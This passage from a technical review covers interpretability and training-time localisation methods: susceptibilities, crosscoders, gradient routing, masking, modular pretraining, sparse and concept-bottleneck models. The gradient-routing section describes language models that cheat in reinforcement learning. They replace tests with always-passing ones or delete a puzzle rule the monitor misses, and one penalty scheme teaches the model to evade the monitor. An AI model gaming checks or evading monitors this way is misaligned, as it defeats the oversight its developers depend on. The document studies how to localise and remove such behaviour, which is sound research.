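For token A, the average product is 0.15, so χ = −(0.15 − 0.25 × 0.5) = −0.025. For token B, the average product is 0.10, so χ = +0.025. The changes that do the most damage overall also make A much harder to predict, which suggests the head helps predict A. The same changes make B easier to predict, so the head probably suppresses B. Baker and colleagues call these two cases expression and suppression. In practice, they first subtract each head's average susceptibility, so the sign is relative to that head's response to other tokens.

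They tested the method on a transformer of the same two-layer design, with 3 million weights. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset, calculated each head's susceptibility to every token, and used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the results. All the heads shared the strongest pattern, which mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second.

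The next pattern accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39% of the variation, but it separated the heads by role. It put the two induction heads and the three heads that work with them on one side, and the other 11 heads on the other. The induction circuit also stood out this way in three other models trained from different starting weights. The method therefore recovered a known circuit without information about which heads belonged to it. In an unfamiliar model, though, a researcher would have to decide whether a pattern that accounts for 0.39% of the variation is worth interpreting. The third pattern was less clear. It grouped three heads that match brackets with two others, including one whose role Baker and colleagues couldn't explain.

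Susceptibilities correlated very little with the damage from ablating a head. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the metric provides information that ablation doesn't. But it also means that a head's strong susceptibility to code is a poor guide to whether the model needs that head for code.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) later studied larger models. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, they calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, which gave each token a list of numbers, one for each head. They grouped tokens with similar lists and found 510 clusters they could interpret. For instance, an asterisk used for multiplication was in a different cluster from one used for formatting. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

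Half of the clusters matched SAE features from Pythia-70M, which Gordon and colleagues take as evidence that the two methods find the same structure. This is encouraging, but the methods would probably agree to some extent even if neither had found much about what the network learned. Many of the clusters they describe contain only one token, such as an opening bracket, and Heap and colleagues showed that SAEs find single-token features even in random networks. The clusters also group the data by how all the heads respond together, so they don't link any one head to a particular kind of data.

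Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that sparsely filled grids would be better for learning to complete the path. When the researchers retrained the network with more of the sparse grids, it learned to make paths sooner. With more densely filled grids, it learned more slowly. So susceptibilities can correctly predict the effect of a change in the training data, but this experiment measured the response of the whole network. None of these studies tested a prediction about a single component in the same way.

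The method is hard to use on larger networks mainly because each component needs its own set of samples. Baker and colleagues also say that the effect of the sampling settings on the results is poorly understood.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer with checkpoints from before and after a stage of training can compare them to attribute a change to that stage, without scoring any of the data. This comparison, called model diffing, is easiest for parts that keep their place in the network, such as neurons and attention heads. Suppose a model capitalises defined terms correctly in 60% of contracts before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. If restoring one neuron's old weights in the new model lowers this to 85%, then 5 of the 30 percentage points depend on the change to that neuron. Another neuron might make up for part of the loss, so the true contribution could be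 larger.

Learned features are harder to compare, because SAE features vary with the random seed. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both models. For each text, it reads the activations of the old model, *x*_old, and the new one, *x*_new, and calculates a single activation *z*ⱼ for each feature. Every feature has two directions, *d*ⱼ,old and *d*ⱼ,new, which the crosscoder uses to reconstruct the two sets of activations. In the basic version, training minimises

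‖*x*_old − *x̂*_old‖² + ‖*x*_new − *x̂*_new‖² + λ Σⱼ *z*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ,old‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ,new‖),

where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Researchers then compare the lengths of the two directions using

‖*d*ⱼ,new‖ / (‖*d*ⱼ,old‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ,new‖).

A value of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, and a value of 1 suggests that fine-tuning created it.

The penalty can make an old feature look new. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the old model and 2 in the new one, with λ = 1 and *z*ⱼ = 1 whenever the concept is present. For the old model, a direction of length *c* gives a loss of (0.4 − *c*)² + *c*. This is lowest at *c* = 0, so training removes the old direction. For the new model, the best length is 1.5. The ratio is 1.5/1.5 = 1, even though fine-tuning only strengthened a concept that was already there. Without the penalty, the ratio would be 2/2.4, or 0.83. A researcher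 can detect this mistake by keeping the feature's activations fixed and refitting the old direction without the penalty.

The crosscoder can also split a concept shared by both models into two features, one for the old model and one for the new. If the concept has a direction of length 1 in each model, a single shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared one. A feature that appears to be new could therefore duplicate something the old model already had. Limiting the number of active features, as TopK SAEs do, favours the shared feature because it uses one feature instead of two.

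Even a feature that really is new can be attributed only to the training stage as a whole, since any text in that stage might have contributed to it. The feature might also be a side effect of fine-tuning on almost anything. To check this, a developer could fine-tune another copy of the old model on unrelated text and see whether the same feature appears. As with any SAE feature, only an intervention can show whether the feature affects the behaviour.

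### Components that change jobs during training

Even with a perfect record of the data that shaped a component, a developer could be wrong to assume that the component's job is to handle data of that kind. The attention heads that Wang and colleagues followed illustrate this problem.

They ablated each head at two checkpoints and listed the 1,000 predictions that worsened most across 100,000 text samples. At step 8,500, the head labelled 0:7 mattered for completing words such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transformation", and for predicting "than" in phrases that begin with "more". By step 50,000, none of those word completions were on its list, and another head had taken over the comparisons. Head 0:7 now mattered mainly for closing brackets and quotation marks. Two other heads in the same layer also started by memorising short sequences, then became the previous-token heads that the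 induction heads rely on.

A function can also move from one head to another. Early in training, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, though it had shown no sign of involvement at the earlier checkpoint. Head 0:0 was still important for "ago" only at the end of words such as "Santiago" and "archipelago".

If influence scores were calculated for 0:7 while it was first forming, the top texts would probably be full of common word fragments. Those texts might correctly show how the head began, but "completes common words" would describe the finished head poorly. Nobody has done this calculation for 0:7, so it isn't known how much of the early learning remains in its final weights. The lists also include only the predictions that worsened most, so the head could still help slightly with completing common words.

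The change also complicates the selected-effect sense of function, in which a part's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Completing words may explain why 0:7 first developed, while matching brackets explains why training kept adjusting it as it did. Both belong to its history, so a developer who wants a single answer has to choose which period counts. Scores from several checkpoints would at least show whether the influential data changed.

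The data that shaped a component may not show everything it does, even if its job never changes. XML files of colour settings were among the texts that did most to speed up the formation of induction heads in Pythia, but an induction head can continue any repeated sequence, including a character's name in a novel. Removing one to make the model worse at XML would also damage its ability to copy names. The training data can suggest what to test, but the developer still has to test the finished component on other kinds of text.

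## Training a network so that chosen components hold chosen behaviours

A developer who controls the training can decide in advance which weights each kind of text may change, instead of working out afterwards which data shaped a component. Boglioni and colleagues in this way confined details about invented people to chosen weights, and the InterpBench networks had loss terms for particular components. Those were test cases, but the same idea could keep a model's knowledge of a subject such as virology in a part of the network that the developer can remove.

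### Routing gradients by label

Ordinary training lets every text adjust every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, blocks some of those adjustments. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Label some of the training data, for example as virology.
2. Set aside a region of the network, such as a few extra neurons in each layer.
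3. Train as usual, but multiply each gradient by a mask *m*, so that *w* ← *w* − η · *m* · ∂*L*/∂*w*. For virology text, *m* is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. For other text it can be 1 everywhere.
4. After training, delete the region.

The whole network still makes each prediction. The mask only affects which weights learn from it.

Suppose a model's score for a virology answer is *s* = *u* + *v*, where *u* is a general weight and *v* is in the region. Both weights start at 0, the loss is ½(*s* − 1)², and the learning rate η is 0.5. The gradient for each weight is *s* − 1, which starts at −1. In ordinary training, both weights rise to 0.5 in one step, and deleting *v* leaves half of the score. With routing, only *v* rises, first to 0.5, then to 0.75, and on towards 1, so deleting it leaves a score of 0.

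Routing can also work when some labels are missing. If *v* has reached 0.9 when an unlabelled virology text arrives, the gradient is only −0.1, so *u* rises by just 0.05. If the same text had come first, *u* would have risen by 0.5. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The region has already learned features that help with the unlabelled text, so the other weights have less to learn.

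### Removing a topic with its region

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed one token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California. The entry had therefore come to represent more than its label, which helps when labels are too narrow but also means that the label doesn't fully describe the component.

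They next tried to remove stories about trees and forests from a model with 28 million weights. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed the topic better than discarding the labelled ones and training from scratch. When all of them had labels, discarding them was the method most robust to retraining on 64 such stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

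A larger test shows this cost clearly. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons had the following effects:

| Stage | Rise in loss on virology | Rise in loss on ordinary web text |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons deleted | 1.687 | 1.939 |
| After repair and an attempt to restore virology | 0.182 | 0.032 |

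The deletion initially did more damage to ordinary text than to virology. With ordinary text as the only control, the region's specificity for virology was just 0.47. The researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and on two virology texts to see whether its ability in virology would return. The remaining damage was mostly to virology, and it was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens. The region evidently held some knowledge of virology, but the model also depended on it for other text.

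### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that trains the rest of the model to work without the region. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats text in three ways:

- Text labelled for removal changes only the region's weights.
- For text that is confidently labelled as safe, the region is off while the model makes its prediction.
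- Unlabelled text trains the whole model.

The method also masks the gradients of the weights directly. Cloud and colleagues had masked gradients as they passed back through activations, which changes the gradients of earlier weights and still lets the labelled text update some weights outside the region.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The region reserved for biology was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given loss on general topics, the masked model was worse at biology than either comparison model. This is plausible because a medical article can teach a model biology even if it is labelled "medicine".

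General knowledge fell by as much as it would have with 5% or 6% less training compute. Shilov and colleagues argue that more reliable removal can justify this loss in some settings.

They also measured how many steps of further training on a mixture of biology and other text it took to restore the lost ability. A model that had unlearned biology after training recovered in 50 steps, while the masked model took 350, as many as the model trained without biology or its neighbouring subjects. But the masked model was slightly worse in general, which could slow its relearning. When the researchers compared it with filtered models that had stopped training early and were equally weak, its later recovery resembled that of the model whose training data left out only biology articles.

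These models are small, and the evidence comes from measuring their loss on text, not their ability to answer dangerous questions. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could get around the removal by putting the missing information in the prompt.

### Measuring leakage

Unlabelled text can still teach the weights outside the region. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage with models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the ability to remove. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus various amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. This let them convert the loss of a masked model, after deletion of its region, into the amount of Spanish that an ordinary model would need to do equally well. Then

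leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

In one case, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The masked model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.7%. In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Discarding the labelled text has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from the unlabelled Spanish.

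These percentages may be too low. Deleting a region can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests, but not when they measured leakage. The measure also treats everything outside the region as a whole, so it can't show which of the remaining components learned Spanish.

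Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by comparing the size of each gradient with the size of the weights it would change. Even without masks, Spanish text mainly updated the region, but the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages. They suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size.

### Separate modules for separate abilities

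A developer may want to give a vaccine laboratory access to a model's virology knowledge and remove that knowledge for everyone else. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with a shared core and one small module for each restricted subject. They score each ability by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to match the modular model's loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the modular model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training.

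In a model trained on children's stories, removing the module for stories about deadlines left a ratio of 0.61 on those stories, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without any of them. Most of the ability to predict such stories evidently comes from general language skills, so removing a module can't reduce performance on the topic to that of an untrained model.

The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With all of the data labelled, removing modules worked about as well as training five separate filtered models, using a fifth of the compute. Adding LoRA adapters after training on general text also worked about as well, although the adapters interfered with each other when several were active. With only half of the data labelled, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60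 for the modules and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

Roland and colleagues deliberately left the assignment incomplete by updating the core weights as well as the module on half of the batches of specialist text, because this makes the model more competent in the subject. The results held up in models with up to 5 billion weights, although the team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. They don't know whether later training on human ratings would weaken the separation.

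### Testing an assigned behaviour by ablation

Gradient routing can also target behaviours, such as cheating to get a higher reward during training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter, to language models whose original weights stayed fixed. When a monitor detected cheating in an answer, training on that answer updated only the forget adapter, while training on other answers updated both.

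In one task, Qwen3-8B had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return a program that tested the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, which the monitor detected, or by deleting the rule against reusing numbers, which the monitor missed. Penalising detected cheating taught the model to delete the rule in about 26% of its answers. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers before the researchers removed the forget adapter, and almost never afterwards. When it could not cheat, its solve rate was also 16 percentage points higher than before training.

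Ward and colleagues checked the assignment by training the same two adapters without routing. When they removed one of these adapters, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers, so removing an adapter was not enough by itself to stop the cheating. They also ran the model with only the forget adapter to test whether it was sufficient for cheating, and concluded that the cheating was entirely localized in that adapter.

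However, the model never developed the undetected forms of cheating during this training, perhaps because the detected form already earned full reward. The result doesn't show that the adapter would have absorbed them. In some smaller tests, undetected cheating did occur throughout training, and removing the adapter still reduced it. But Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. In exploratory runs, the gradients separated less clearly between the adapters than Shilov and colleagues had found.

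A second experiment shows why the other components need testing too. Qwen3-32B was trained on records of coding tasks, half of which contained cheating. When prompted to cheat, the model without its forget adapter never did so on 99 tasks, while the original model cheated on about 30%. The original weights hadn't changed, so the retain adapter must have suppressed a tendency that was still in them. Training on honest solutions alone didn't have this effect. The retain adapter may have learned to counteract the forget adapter while both were active. Someone who looked only at the fall in cheating after the deletion could easily have concluded that the deleted adapter held all of the model's tendency to cheat.

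Routing often left the model worse at the intended task than penalising cheating did. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter, because unflagged answers train both adapters. Ward and colleagues say that developers should weigh this loss against the risk that penalising cheating teaches a model to evade its monitor, and that they can combine the two methods.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

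Developers can make the connections between components sparse enough to follow, rather than assigning behaviours to components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, eventually leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

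They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced the activation of everything outside it with its average. These circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

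The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the mechanism than a small circuit alone.

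But a component can still do other jobs. The task uses only nine of the 41 connections that the parts of the quotation circuit have to the rest of the network, and some parts had a different meaning on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, but that one weight can take part in many circuits.

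Not everyone accepts that the circuits are faithful. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues themselves say that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

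Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. A post about the same approach, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this a "terrible cost" but considers it worthwhile for very clean circuits. Gao and colleagues don't expect to train the most capable models this way. They hope to learn from smaller sparse models what to look for in ordinary ones, or to train a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception.

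### Concepts built into the output

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give up much less in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They argue that methods applied after training explain a model that nobody trained to make those explanations valid. They therefore build the conditions for a faithful explanation into the data, the architecture and the loss. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights and a layer of named concepts just before its output. To train it, they built a system that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts.

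Each concept adds a known amount to the logit of each possible word. Suppose "contract law" adds 1.5 to the logit of "Tenant", "formal style" adds 0.5, and the part of the activations without a named concept adds 2.0. These amounts add up to exactly 4.0, the full logit, so there is no reconstruction error as there is with a sparse autoencoder. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a concept directly. But half of this logit comes from the unnamed part, and an exact sum doesn't show whether the "contract law" concept is active only on contract law or which earlier neurons and attention heads activated it.

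The design also helps with input attribution. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked words, so a missing word is a normal input for it. The classifier given "A and film" was not trained on inputs with missing words.

The concept layer contains 4% of the model's weights. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models differ in other ways. Madsen and colleagues tested the effect more directly by training smaller models with and without the layer. Over a thousandfold range of compute, the layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with compute. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on them.

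### Behaviours nobody labelled

Gradient routing requires a developer to foresee a behaviour and label at least some examples of it. Absorption can extend the assignment to similar examples, but Ward and colleagues warn that it fails if what the adapter learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds of cheating. If a model learned to flatter its users from ordinary, unlabelled conversations, the general weights would learn this as in any other model, and the developer would have to look for the responsible components with the usual methods. Sparse training needs no such labels, but it doesn't control which components learn a behaviour. Steerling-8B has labels for thousands of concepts, and anything they don't cover has to pass through the unnamed part of the model.

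Some behaviours may be impossible to separate even with perfect labels. Making vaccines and making biological weapons, for example, require some of the same knowledge, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate abilities that overlap this much.

The label also determines only which text a region learns from, so a region trained on virology papers might learn the format of a scientific paper as well as facts about viruses. Roland and colleagues reduced this risk by including general scientific papers in the core's training data, so that the core would learn the format. A developer could test for the problem by removing the virology region and checking whether the model gets worse at papers on other subjects, such as astronomy.
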